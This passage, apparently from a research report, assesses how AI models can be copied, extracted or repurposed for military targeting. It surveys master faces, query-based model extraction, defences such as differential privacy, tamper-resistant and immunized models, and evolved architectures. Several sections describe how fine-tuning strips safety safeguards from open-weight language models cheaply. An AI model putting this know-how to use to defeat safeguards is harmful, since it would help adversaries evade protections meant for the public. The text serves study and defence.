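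The advisory does not measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation, and its dates are imprecise. It puts DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as sources include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The skills it lists are mostly coding, reasoning and writing, and none involves finding targets in pictures. However, the Chinese military researchers in Reuters' review had used distillation for defence systems.

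### Master fingerprints and master faces

An attacker can also search for an input that a recognition system accepts as many different people. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) did this for the small fingerprint sensors in phones, using a technique called latent variable evolution. The technique searches the latent space of a generator, a network that does the reverse of an encoder and turns a list of numbers, here 100, into an image. An evolutionary algorithm samples many lists, makes a fingerprint from each, counts how many people's stored prints it matches, and draws the next sample from around the best. Each search ran for three days and needed only the matcher's results.

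At a false match rate of 0.1%, the best print matched 22.50% of people who had played no part in the search. The system stored 12 partial prints per person and accepted a match with any of them, so an ordinary print would match about 1.2% of people by chance. At a stricter rate of 0.01%, a print evolved at that setting matched only 1.11% of people. Prints transferred unevenly to other matchers. At 0.1%, one print matched 2.78% and 3.61% of people on two systems that the search had not used, only two or three times the chance level.

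*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) applied the idea to faces. Nine generated faces matched 40% to 60% of the 5,749 people in a standard collection, on three recognition systems. The researchers used the same people for the search and the scoring, which inflates the result. They also tried to skip the search by computing nine ideal embeddings, which together covered about 92% of the collection, and turning them into pictures. The software detected a face in only two of the nine pictures, and none matched more than about 2% of people.

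*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested published master faces on six newer models. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about what any stranger's face would achieve. Earlier work had reported 17% to 22% on people left out of the search. This is good evidence that a master face does not work on a system its maker never tried. It does not show that the newer models would resist a fresh search aimed at them. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) reports considerable coverage on six systems with fewer than ten faces.

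Master faces are more useful for unlocking phones and doors than for targeting. A wanted person gains nothing from a face that matches many people on a watch list. An opponent might show such faces to a surveillance camera to flood its operators with false alarms, but would first need to query the camera's face recognition system or a close copy of it.

### What defences cost

Query limits slow an attacker but don't stop one with many accounts. If a provider allowed each account 10,000 queries a day, finding babbage's width with 4 million queries would take 400 days from one account but one day from 400. To catch this, a provider has to pool and compare its customers' queries, which Carlini and colleagues warn creates its own privacy risks. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which would harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

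Extraction takes more queries when a model's outputs are less detailed. When Carlini and colleagues could not see the probabilities behind a model's answers, their most efficient attack needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or raise its cost, which gives customers less control over the model's output. A face recognition service that returns only "match" or "no match" hides the embeddings from an attacker, who can still use those answers to search for master faces.

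Encryption can protect a stolen gallery. In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), Vishnu Boddeti compared face embeddings without decrypting them and lost very little accuracy. Each encrypted embedding took up 16 kilobytes, and each comparison took 0.01 seconds, which is fast enough for a passport gate. At that speed, the 10 million comparisons in the earlier market example would take about 28 hours if done one at a time, though later schemes are faster. The protection fails if the enemy captures a device that contains the decryption key.

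Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. The developer adds random noise during training so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5 one record can change the odds by a factor of about 1.6, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000, though real attacks usually achieve far less than the guarantee permits. In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a membership attack on models with this protection did no better than chance, to within statistical error.

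How much accuracy differential privacy sacrifices depends on whether the developer trains from scratch or fine-tunes a pretrained model. Training from scratch with ε = 8, Soham De, Leonard Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), while ordinary training of similar networks gives about 95%. When they fine-tuned a pretrained model on ImageNet with the same ε, they came within 4.3 percentage points of the best unprotected result, but the privacy guarantee didn't cover people in the pretraining data. Many developers can do without the noise, since *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that standard measures against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) greatly weaken LiRA without reducing accuracy.

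### What private weights still prevent

A model available only as an online service is a poor component for a weapon. A drone that had to send each picture to a distant server would lose its targeting whenever jamming like that in Ukraine cut its radio link. The model's owner can also refuse a customer, log their queries and close their account, but can't do any of these things to someone who has downloaded the weights.

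Private weights also make adversarial examples harder to design. The attacker has to develop them on a public model or a distilled copy, and in Huang and colleagues' tests such examples did not transfer reliably to the target. This helps protect a military system that an enemy cannot query and has not captured.

A distilled copy removes the first of these protections, since its owner can run it anywhere. Copying a leading chatbot takes money, many accounts and the computers for training, which a company like Alibaba has and the poorly supported groups in the 2019 warning do not. But those groups may not need to make their own copy, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their models. If the American agencies are right about how the two companies trained them, anyone can download abilities that the original developers had tried to keep behind a paid service. For face recognition,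 it matters even less whether any one company keeps its weights private, because good encoders are already public.

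## Can a model be released in a form that resists repurposing?

Developers can make a downloadable model harder to adapt to a particular task, but independent testers usually find much less protection than the developers reported. Protection is most durable when developers withhold a separate body of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Even then, an adversary with the right data may be able to restore that knowledge with less than $100 of computing. Targeting is less suited to blocking, because many civilian users want a model to find people and vehicles in pictures.

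### Self-destructing models

A licence or a content filter does little to stop someone who has a model's weights from misusing it. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed altering the weights before release to make the model hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task. One misuse they wanted to prevent was adapting an object recognition model so that shop-bought drones act as loitering munitions, which search for a target and then dive into it. This misuse is close to the 2019 example.

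The developer needs labelled data for two tasks, one to keep and one to block. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the blocked task, as an adversary would. This is the inner loop.
2. After each inner step, measure how badly the copy does the blocked task.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the copy would have done worse, while the original still does the permitted task well. This is the outer loop.
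4. Improve the simulated adversary's settings, so that the next round is a harder test.

Let θ be the weights that the developer will release, and θₖ the simulated adversary's weights after k steps of fine-tuning from θ. A loss, L, is a number that rises as a model's predictions get worse. With K inner steps, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

L_keep(θ) − [L_block(θ₁) + L_block(θ₂) + … + L_block(θ_K)] / K.

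Suppose K is 4 and the developer is comparing two sets of weights. The first has a loss of 0.30 on the permitted task, and the adversary's losses on the blocked task are 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which average 0.40. The total is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The second set does slightly worse on the permitted task, with a loss of 0.35, but the adversary's losses are 0.70, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.68, which average 0.69. The total is 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.34, which is lower, so training favours the second set. Giving both answers to a yes-or-no question equal probability also produces a loss of 0.69, so the adversary has gained almost nothing from four steps of fine-tuning.

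Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The researchers first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Blocking would have been pointless with the original text, because even a model starting from random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

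The developers measured success by comparing the released model with one that had random weights, giving both the same number of examples of the blocked task. If the released model learns no better, its pretraining gives the adversary no advantage on that task. The test adversary could try 50 combinations of training settings and fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as the random one, even though the developers had simulated only 16 steps of fine-tuning when training it. It remained accurate at identifying professions. An older method, which removed gender information without simulating any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect once the adversary fine-tuned the model.

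This shows the idea can work under easy conditions. The model was tiny, and the real adversary used the same kind of fine-tuning as the simulated adversary, on text from the same collection. Henderson and colleagues also left open whether users could still adapt such a model to harmless tasks its developers had not trained it to keep.

### Image models

Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on one kind of picture and badly on another. According to the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), most versions lower the released model's accuracy without simulating an adversary. They therefore have the same defect as the older method in the gender experiment.

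Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, added the simulated adversary. They pretrained a classifier on ten easy categories of photograph and blocked it from being adapted to CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the adversary's data, the protected model was right 10.4% to 15.2% of the time on the blocked task, where guessing gives 10%. The unprotected model reached up to 85.1%. A model that started from random weights reached 62.7%, so an adversary would have done better to train from scratch than to use the protected weights. Accuracy on the permitted task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

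Hong and colleagues got much weaker protection from SOPHON in their own benchmark. The permitted and blocked pictures came from CIFAR and STL, two collections with the same kinds of object. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the blocked pictures from 24.8% to as much as 72.9%. The protection also reduced accuracy on the permitted pictures, which was 69.5% before any attack, compared with 88.2% for an unprotected model. For each of the five methods in the benchmark, at least one attack brought accuracy on the blocked pictures back above 50%.

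The two tests used different networks and settings, so the gap may have several causes. A likely one is that Hong and colleagues attempted a harder task. Recognising a lorry relies on much the same features in both collections, so a model can hardly lose them for one and keep them for the other.

Model immunization has the same aim as SOPHON. One version makes the blocked task slow to learn. If the embeddings of the relevant pictures vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, ordinary training picks up the small differences very slowly. The condition number measures this imbalance. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) presents a method that raises it for the blocked task while keeping it low for the original one. The embeddings still contain the information the blocked task needs, so the method only delays an adversary.

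In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, reported tests of four immunization methods. They kept the blocked task the same but let the adversary's data, training settings or starting point differ from those the developers had rehearsed against. If U is the adversary's final performance, their measure of protection is

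100 × (U without immunization − U with immunization) / U without immunization.

One immunization method aims to stop an image generator from learning to imitate any of several painters. Its average protection was 20.77% against the attack its developers expected and −5.30% against one they did not expect. Zero means no protection, and a negative figure means that the immunized model learned the blocked task better than the original model did.

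The tests most relevant to targeting involved recognising makes and models of car. Li and colleagues tried two methods on two collections of car photographs. After an attack that differed from the rehearsed one, the protection had disappeared in two cases (−8.80% and −2.25%) and partly survived in the other two (16.95% and 26.55%). The −8.80% result is weak evidence about useful classifiers, because even the unprotected model in that test was right only about 5% of the time.

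These results all arise because the inner loop simulates only the attacks that the developer anticipated, and a real adversary can use others. Li and colleagues immunized models against a wider range of attacks, but protection still fell when the adversary used an attack outside that range. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a newer method for language models and acknowledges similar limits. Protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs from the examples used in training, or when the adversary fine-tunes more aggressively. Stronger protection can also reduce the model's general abilities.

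### Language models

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the two loops to large language models, mainly changing what the outer loop rewards. When they rewarded wrong predictions on a dangerous subject, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the adversary's training, and the adversary quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the model spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words, held the adversary back throughout the simulated training. They tested the safeguards against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

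But Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues warned against relying on such methods in their current state (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left the method out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), citing two evaluations which found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills.

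*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It covered 21 open-weight language models, five of them with added defences, including the one by Tamirisa and colleagues. A standard test scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. For every model, at least one form of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. According to a review of earlier work that the paper cites, developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best methods lasted several hundred under outside testing.

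TamperBench mainly measures whether a model refuses, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford compared a leading unlearning method with leaving medical text out of the training data. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, an adversary needed 1.5 times as much text to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo unlearning, and 13 times as much to undo the filtering of individual words and word fragments. The advantage of filtering grew with the size of the model.

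*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, withholding text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged 8% to 10% of documents. The strictest filter removed them all, and a milder one used a small classifier to let some harmless documents back in. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood.

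That safeguard is still cheap to overcome. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as the adversary used. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. They ran a similar test on models that learn patterns in proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and had little effect on other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, costing $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better.

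These prices apply only if the adversary already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a more serious obstacle than computing. They note that a set of research datasets and tests on dangerous knowledge, including the biology texts they used, cost more than $200,000 to make. Data is much less of an obstacle for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could answer questions about the withheld subject when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Teaching the model false facts about the subject worked no better than filtering alone. *DETER* (2026) instead uses the withheld text during pretraining to make the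 subject harder to learn later.

### Can developers block targeting?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, which a developer can remove while leaving the rest intact. They suggest it has not worked well for problems such as toxic language because these are general tendencies, which draw on material from all over the data.

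Finding people in pictures is closer to the second case. A rescue team searching a flooded valley and an attacker searching for soldiers both need a drone that can detect people from above. They differ in what they do after the model detects someone, and the picture contains nothing that shows which of them is using the model.

The formula for self-destructing models gives the developer nothing to minimise when the permitted and blocked tasks are the same. The adversary can then use the model as released, without fine-tuning, so the formula becomes L(θ) − L(θ), which is zero whatever the weights are. Any change that makes the model worse for the attacker makes it worse for the rescue team by the same amount.

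Most real pairs of tasks overlap only partly. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* finds that, for simple linear models, whether an effective block is possible depends on the angle between the main directions in which the harmful data and the original training data vary. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a permitted task relies on one direction in the latent space and a harmful task on another, and the developer completely flattens the harmful direction. The permitted signal then keeps a fraction of its strength equal to the sine of the angle between the two directions. It keeps all of its strength at 90 degrees, 87% at 60 degrees, and only 17% at 10 degrees, where noise may obscure what is left.

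Pathogen biology appears to be near the favourable end of that range, and detecting people is near the other. Several narrower blocks fall in between:

- **Military equipment.** A developer could leave tanks and missile launchers out of the training pictures, and few civilian users would miss them. But an encoder that has learned to recognise tractors, lorries and excavators already represents tracks, wheels and metal bodies, so an adversary might need few labelled pictures to add tanks. The protein models offer some encouragement, since they did not readily generalise to the virus families that Maiwald and colleagues had left out. A comparable experiment would count how many pictures of tanks it takes to restore normal accuracy.
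- **Views from above.** Blocking all overhead pictures would hinder targeting from drones, but also mapping, crop surveys and disaster relief.
- **Faces.** A general-purpose encoder that could not tell people apart would still be useful for recognising plants or furniture. A dedicated face model has no other purpose to preserve.

Blocking fine-tuning would not stop an operator from adding people to a face model's gallery, because that doesn't change the weights. It could hinder only an adversary who had to retrain the encoder for drone footage.

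Text models are no easier to restrict. The developers of ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama, wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions, which are ordinary uses of a language model. Filtering military subjects out of Llama's training data might have made ChatBIT less knowledgeable at first. But its developers had their own military records to train it on, and an intelligence officer can paste a report into the prompt.

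### The cheapest way round

Even a perfect block on a single model would have limited value, because an adversary can choose among three routes to the same ability. The cost of repurposing is therefore

the least of (C_undo, C_afresh, C_other),

where C_undo is the cost of undoing the block, C_afresh the cost of training a model from random weights, and C_other the cost of adapting another open model. Each includes the data and skilled work needed to reach the accuracy the adversary wants.

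Suppose undoing the block costs $20,000, training a new model from scratch costs $500,000, and adapting another model costs $2,000. The adversary will adapt the other model, so making the block ten times as expensive to undo doesn't change what the adversary pays.

Researchers in this field accept these limits. Deng and colleagues, who developed SOPHON, treat training from scratch as the adversary's worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since it could then train a model without safeguards instead. Henderson and colleagues point out that malicious users can turn to an equally capable open model if one exists.

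Models that can be repurposed for targeting already exist, including YOLO, DINOv3 and good face encoders. Their developers cannot recall the copies people have already made. Blocking repurposing in the next release would therefore matter only if that release were much better than its predecessors and every developer of a comparable model adopted a similar block.

Under the earlier formula for an attacker's costs, F + h × c / p, the remaining difference may be worth little. A block raises F, the cost of the software, but not the price of drones. If an armed drone costs $500 and the block forces the attacker to spend an extra $2,000 on adapting another model, the attacker loses the price of four drones. If the other model is less accurate, p also falls, and every hit costs the attacker more.

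The extra work might still deter a group that lacks data or skill more than money. If a small group has only a few dozen usable pictures, a block that doubled the number needed could hinder it more than one that doubled its computing bill. Henderson and colleagues used a suitable test for this case, because they fixed the adversary's data and measured how much it could learn.

Blocking an ability in a new open model helps most when the ability can be separated from the model's other abilities and no other open model has it. The protection then lasts until someone releases a comparable model without the block. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, so an unblocked rival may appear soon.

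## Do evolved network structures make a system harder to attack?

Evolved networks resist adversarial examples made on other models somewhat better than ordinary networks do. But an attacker who can see the evolved network can usually push its accuracy close to zero, unless its developers have trained it on adversarial examples. Evolution may therefore reduce inherited weaknesses, mostly while the network stays secret, but it doesn't prevent repurposing.

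A network's structure is the arrangement of its parts, such as the number of layers and how they connect. Developers often copy a published structure, and ordinary training then sets only the weights. An adversary who guesses the structure can train a similar network and prepare attacks on it. Feldman and colleagues wanted armed forces to make their structures harder to guess by evolving them in a simulated environment that scores each network's behaviour.

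### The 1994 algorithm

The algorithm they cite, by Angeline, Saunders and Pollack, is called GNARL. Saunders, Angeline and Pollack, in *Structural and Behavioral Evolution of Recurrent Networks*, give a short account of it. The user fixes the network's inputs and outputs, and evolution may arrange everything in between, including loops that feed a unit's output back to itself. The search runs as follows:

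1. Create a population of random networks.
2. Score each network on the task and select the better half as parents.
3. Copy each parent and change the copy at random, by adding noise to every weight and by adding or deleting units and connections.
4. Return to step 2 with the new population.

The size of the changes depends on how far the parent is from a perfect score. If f is the parent's score and f_max the best possible one, its "temperature" is

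T = 1 − f / f_max.

The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of T, so as T falls, the noise shrinks. Fewer units and connections can change, too. A new connection starts with a weight of zero, so it doesn't initially affect the network's behaviour.

Saunders and colleagues tested GNARL on a simulated ant that had 200 time steps to collect 89 pieces of food along a broken trail. The ant could sense only whether there was food in the square ahead, and could move, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A network that found 42 pieces had a temperature of 1 − 42/89 = 0.53, so GNARL changed its copies a lot, while one that found 82 had a temperature of 0.08, so GNARL changed its copies only a little.

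With populations of 100 networks, one run took 2,090 generations to produce an ant that found 81 pieces of food, and another took 1,595 to produce one that found 82. When the first ant sensed no food, it repeated a cycle of four right turns and one step, while the second mixed turns and steps in a more complex pattern. This difference supports Feldman and colleagues' expectation that evolution can find different networks for the same problem.

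However, both ants always moved forward when they sensed food. An opponent who could plant false food could have misdirected either one without knowing anything about its network's structure. The task rewards moving toward food, so almost any high-scoring network would have had this weakness.

GNARL changes networks only by mutation. Other evolutionary algorithms also combine two parents, as Dong, Wang and colleagues explain in the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026). Many later methods evolve only the structure and train the weights in the usual way.

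An evolutionary search keeps whatever raises the score. Saunders and colleagues scored their networks on collecting food, so their search did not favour networks that were hard to fool. A developer who wants resistance to attack has to score networks on how well they withstand attacks, and the choice of attacks matters a great deal.

### Networks evolved for accuracy

Networks evolved without being scored on resistance to attack are about as easy to fool as hand-designed ones. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2022) tested attacks on five published networks from two evolutionary methods, DENSER and NSGA-Net, and on one hand-designed network for comparison. All six classified more than 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacker had full access to each network and could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on the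 255-step brightness scale.

After a weak attack, which changes the picture in a single step, the hand-designed network had an accuracy of 28.85%. The five evolved networks ranged from 16.37% to 55.06%, and four of them did better than the hand-designed one. A stronger attack, which made 50 smaller changes in sequence and recalculated the best direction each time, reduced the accuracy of all six networks to 0.00%.

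DENSER did better when the limit applied to the total size of the change rather than to each pixel. Under the strongest attack of this kind, it kept 18.10% accuracy, while every other network fell below 0.25%. Valentim and colleagues could not explain the difference. DENSER's accuracy had fallen steadily as they strengthened the attack, from 30.76% with 10 steps to 21.76% with 100, so an even stronger attack might reduce it further.

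A network's structure also seemed to affect the kind of mistakes it made. Under the 50-step attack, DENSER mostly mistook vehicles for other vehicles and animals for other animals. The hand-designed network spread its errors more widely and labelled many pictures as birds or cats. A system that only had to find vehicles would suffer less from DENSER's errors, but one that had to tell a lorry from a car would still fail.

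The same experiments show how easily a test can exaggerate resistance. The NSGA-Net networks rescale each picture before their first layer, which makes an attacker's changes about four times larger. When Valentim and colleagues limited the total change after this rescaling instead of before it, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 0.21% to 40.05%, because the attacker could in effect change the original picture much less.

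### Scoring networks on borrowed attacks

Computing a new attack on every candidate makes an evolutionary search slow. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this by preparing 2,812 adversarial pictures in advance. They made these by attacking four other systems, two of which had defences. A candidate's score was its accuracy on ordinary pictures plus its accuracy on the prepared ones.

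The best evolved network misclassified 18% of ordinary pictures and 42% of adversarial ones. Two other automatic design methods were given the same score to improve. One produced a network that misclassified 25% of ordinary pictures and 75% of adversarial ones, and the other produced one that misclassified 23% and 82%. The evolved network had an unusual structure, with fully connected layers between the convolutional layers that process small patches of a picture. Kotyan and Vargas attribute the other methods' poor results to the narrower range of structures they could choose from.

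The improvement came with more errors on ordinary pictures. When the other two methods searched for accuracy alone, their networks misclassified only 11% and 4% of these pictures. Kotyan and Vargas describe no separate collection of adversarial pictures for the final test, so the search may have favoured networks that happened to suit the 2,812 it used. They write that the evolved network rivals adversarial training, but their figures compare it only with the other design methods.

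Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, came closer to testing the 2019 proposal. They wanted a network that would resist attacks prepared on a known model, such as one an adversary could download. They reasoned that a new structure alone might not be enough, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar boundaries between classes even if their structures differ. They therefore also trained each network to have different weak points from the known model.

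The method uses the input gradient. For each pixel, this gives how much the network's loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss most, and many attacks follow it. If two networks have similar gradients, a change that fools one is likely to fool the other.

Let g_r be the gradient of the known model, called the reference network, and g_c the gradient of the candidate, both for the same picture. Operiano and colleagues trained each candidate to minimise

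classification loss + λ × average of cos(angle between g_c and g_r),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. They call this term the gradient misalignment loss. It is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. If λ is too large, the candidate neglects the task of recognising pictures, and if it is too small, the gradients stay similar.

A simple approximation shows what misalignment achieves. Suppose an attacker makes a small change of size s in the direction of the reference network's gradient. The candidate's loss then changes by about

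s × (length of g_c) × cos(angle between g_c and g_r).

Suppose s is 0.1 and g_c has length 2. The candidate's loss rises by 0.18 if the cosine is 0.9, hardly changes if it is 0, and falls by 0.10 if it is −0.5. In the last case, the attack makes the picture slightly easier for the candidate to classify.

But an attacker who has the candidate can follow its gradient, g_c, instead. The cosine is then 1 and the loss rises by 0.2, however misaligned the candidate's gradient is with the reference network's. Misalignment therefore changes which direction of attack raises the loss most, without necessarily reducing that rise.

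Operiano and colleagues used evolution to choose the network's structure. They kept four or five candidates, each with a different mix of building blocks. In every generation, each candidate produced two children through four or five random changes. They trained each child with gradient misalignment and compared it with the existing candidate most similar in structure. If the child scored higher, it replaced that candidate. Competition between similar structures kept the population varied. After 50 generations, the researchers trained the survivors further.

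A network's score was the lower of its clean accuracy (the share of ordinary pictures it classified correctly) and its adversarial accuracy (the same share for adversarial pictures), so it needed both to score well. A candidate with 90% clean and 30% adversarial accuracy would score 30, and one with 70% and 55% would score 55.

The reference network was ResNet-34, a standard hand-designed image classifier. Operiano and colleagues reported these adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10:

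| Network used to make the adversarial examples | ResNet-34, ordinary training | ResNet-34 structure with misalignment | Evolved structure with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (the reference) | 23.10% | 42.90% | 54.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 36.84% | 47.40% | 53.99% |
| DenseNet | 36.67% | 48.44% | 53.93% |
| VGG | 42.98% | 52.35% | 55.23% |
| SqueezeNet | 44.23% | 52.48% | 55.09% |

The first row overstates the method's benefit because the network that scored 23.10% was tested on adversarial examples made using that same network, while the other two were tested on examples made using a different one. The ResNet-18 row is a fairer comparison because none of the three networks was tested on examples made using itself. In that row, misalignment raised adversarial accuracy by 10.56 percentage points, and the evolved structure added another 6.59. Against examples made using VGG and SqueezeNet,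 the evolved structure added less than 3 points.

A structure evolved for one task also helped on another. Operiano and colleagues took a structure they had evolved on CIFAR-10 and trained it from scratch on handwritten Japanese characters. Its adversarial accuracy was 94.40%, compared with 89.10% for the ResNet-34 structure with misalignment. The CIFAR-10 search appears to have scored candidates on the same test pictures that supplied the final figures, which would have favoured the evolved networks slightly. The result on the characters avoids this bias because the search did not use them.

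The CIFAR-10 networks were not very accurate even on ordinary pictures. The evolved network classified 81.09% of them correctly and ResNet-34 with ordinary training 78.40%, while the networks in the 2022 tests all exceeded 93%. Operiano and colleagues used default training settings for all their networks, so the comparison is even-handed, but the gain may not hold in a well-tuned system. They also reported no evolved network trained without misalignment, so their results cannot show the effect of a new structure alone, the approach Feldman and colleagues proposed.

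A smaller experiment, with 10,000 training pictures, gave a less favourable result. The evolved network with the best clean accuracy scored 63.17% on adversarial pictures, while the hand-designed reference structure with misalignment scored 63.06%. Another hand-designed structure with the same kind of training scored only 43.32%. Structure made a difference, but evolution produced no network much more resistant than the better of these two simple designs.

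That evolved network classified only 57.80% of the ordinary pictures correctly, a lower share than for the adversarial ones. Operiano and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and think it is specific to small datasets. A possible explanation, based on the approximation above, is that the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so a change that harms the reference network helps the other one. Such a score is little evidence of how the network would cope with an attack designed for it.

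Operiano and colleagues never tried an attack of that kind. Like Kotyan and Vargas, they made all their adversarial examples on other networks. Their results are therefore evidence about an adversary that has only public models. The adversary in the 2019 warning fits that description until a drone crashes behind its lines, when it could recover the drone's own model.

### Attacks on the evolved network itself

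In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) attacked each candidate network directly during the search, arguing that borrowed examples are a poor substitute. They left adversarial training out of the search so that any resistance would come from the network's structure.

The evolutionary search had to use the weak, single-step attack, because a stronger one would probably have reduced every candidate's adversarial accuracy to nearly zero and left the algorithm with no differences to select from. This is a serious obstacle to the 2019 proposal, because evolution can improve a network gradually only if some candidates already resist an attack a little better than others.

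Valentim and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy only on pictures that a network had classified correctly before the attack. A network that labels every picture a cat would therefore score 100%, because it still labels all the cats correctly under attack, although it has learned nothing. To keep the search from favouring such networks, they penalised any candidate that gave the same answer for more than 90% of the pictures.

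With C for clean accuracy and A for adversarial accuracy, the score was

17 × C × A / (C + 16 × A).

This is a weighted average that gives clean accuracy 16 times the weight of adversarial accuracy. The best candidate scored 0.798, with C = 0.8749 and A = 0.3325. Under the rule used by Operiano and colleagues, the same network would have scored 0.3325, so their search would have favored resistance to attack much more strongly.

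Valentim and colleagues then trained the best network for longer and compared it with an NSGA-Net network, whose structure had served as the starting point for the search. The table gives average clean accuracy, followed by average adversarial accuracy under the same limit on each pixel as in the 2022 tests:

| Test | NSGA-Net, ordinary training | NERO-Net, ordinary training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
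|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| One-step attack | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| 20-step attack | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |

Evolution raised accuracy by about 8 points against the one-step attack, the only one of the two attacks included in the score, but barely improved it against the 20-step attack. Adversarial training raised NERO-Net's accuracy against the 20-step attack from 0.13% to 44.69%, so nearly all the useful protection came from the training.

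After adversarial training, the older structure, NSGA-Net, did better against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with 47.13% accuracy to NERO-Net's 40.40%. When the limit applied to the total size of the change, NERO-Net did better on a shorter version of the test, with 70.98% to NSGA-Net's 60.79%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net, which has about eight times as many weights, needed more training or different settings. This is possible, but they have not yet shown it.

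Researchers have mostly moved toward using evolution to support other defences. Dong and colleagues' survey includes a table of eight representative evolutionary defences, only one of which evolves network structures. The others search for things like useful adversarial examples to train on, better training settings, or the parts of a picture that contain a backdoor trigger. Dong and colleagues conclude that evolution "rarely replaces the underlying learning or security mechanism".

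The survey also covers work closer to the 2019 proposal's simulated environment. SERL combines neuroevolution with reinforcement learning to produce flight controllers that cope with faults and changing conditions. ROMANCE evolves a varied population of attackers while training a team of cooperating agents against them, so each side must respond to the other's improvements. A military simulation could use the same approach, but the resulting networks would learn to resist only the kinds of attack that the simulated opponents could discover.

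### Is a secret structure a sound defence?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. This means that only the key should need to be secret. Users can change a key in minutes, but a designer cannot easily replace a whole system after a spy or a captured machine reveals it. Engineers now apply this idea, called Kerckhoffs's principle, to computer security in general.

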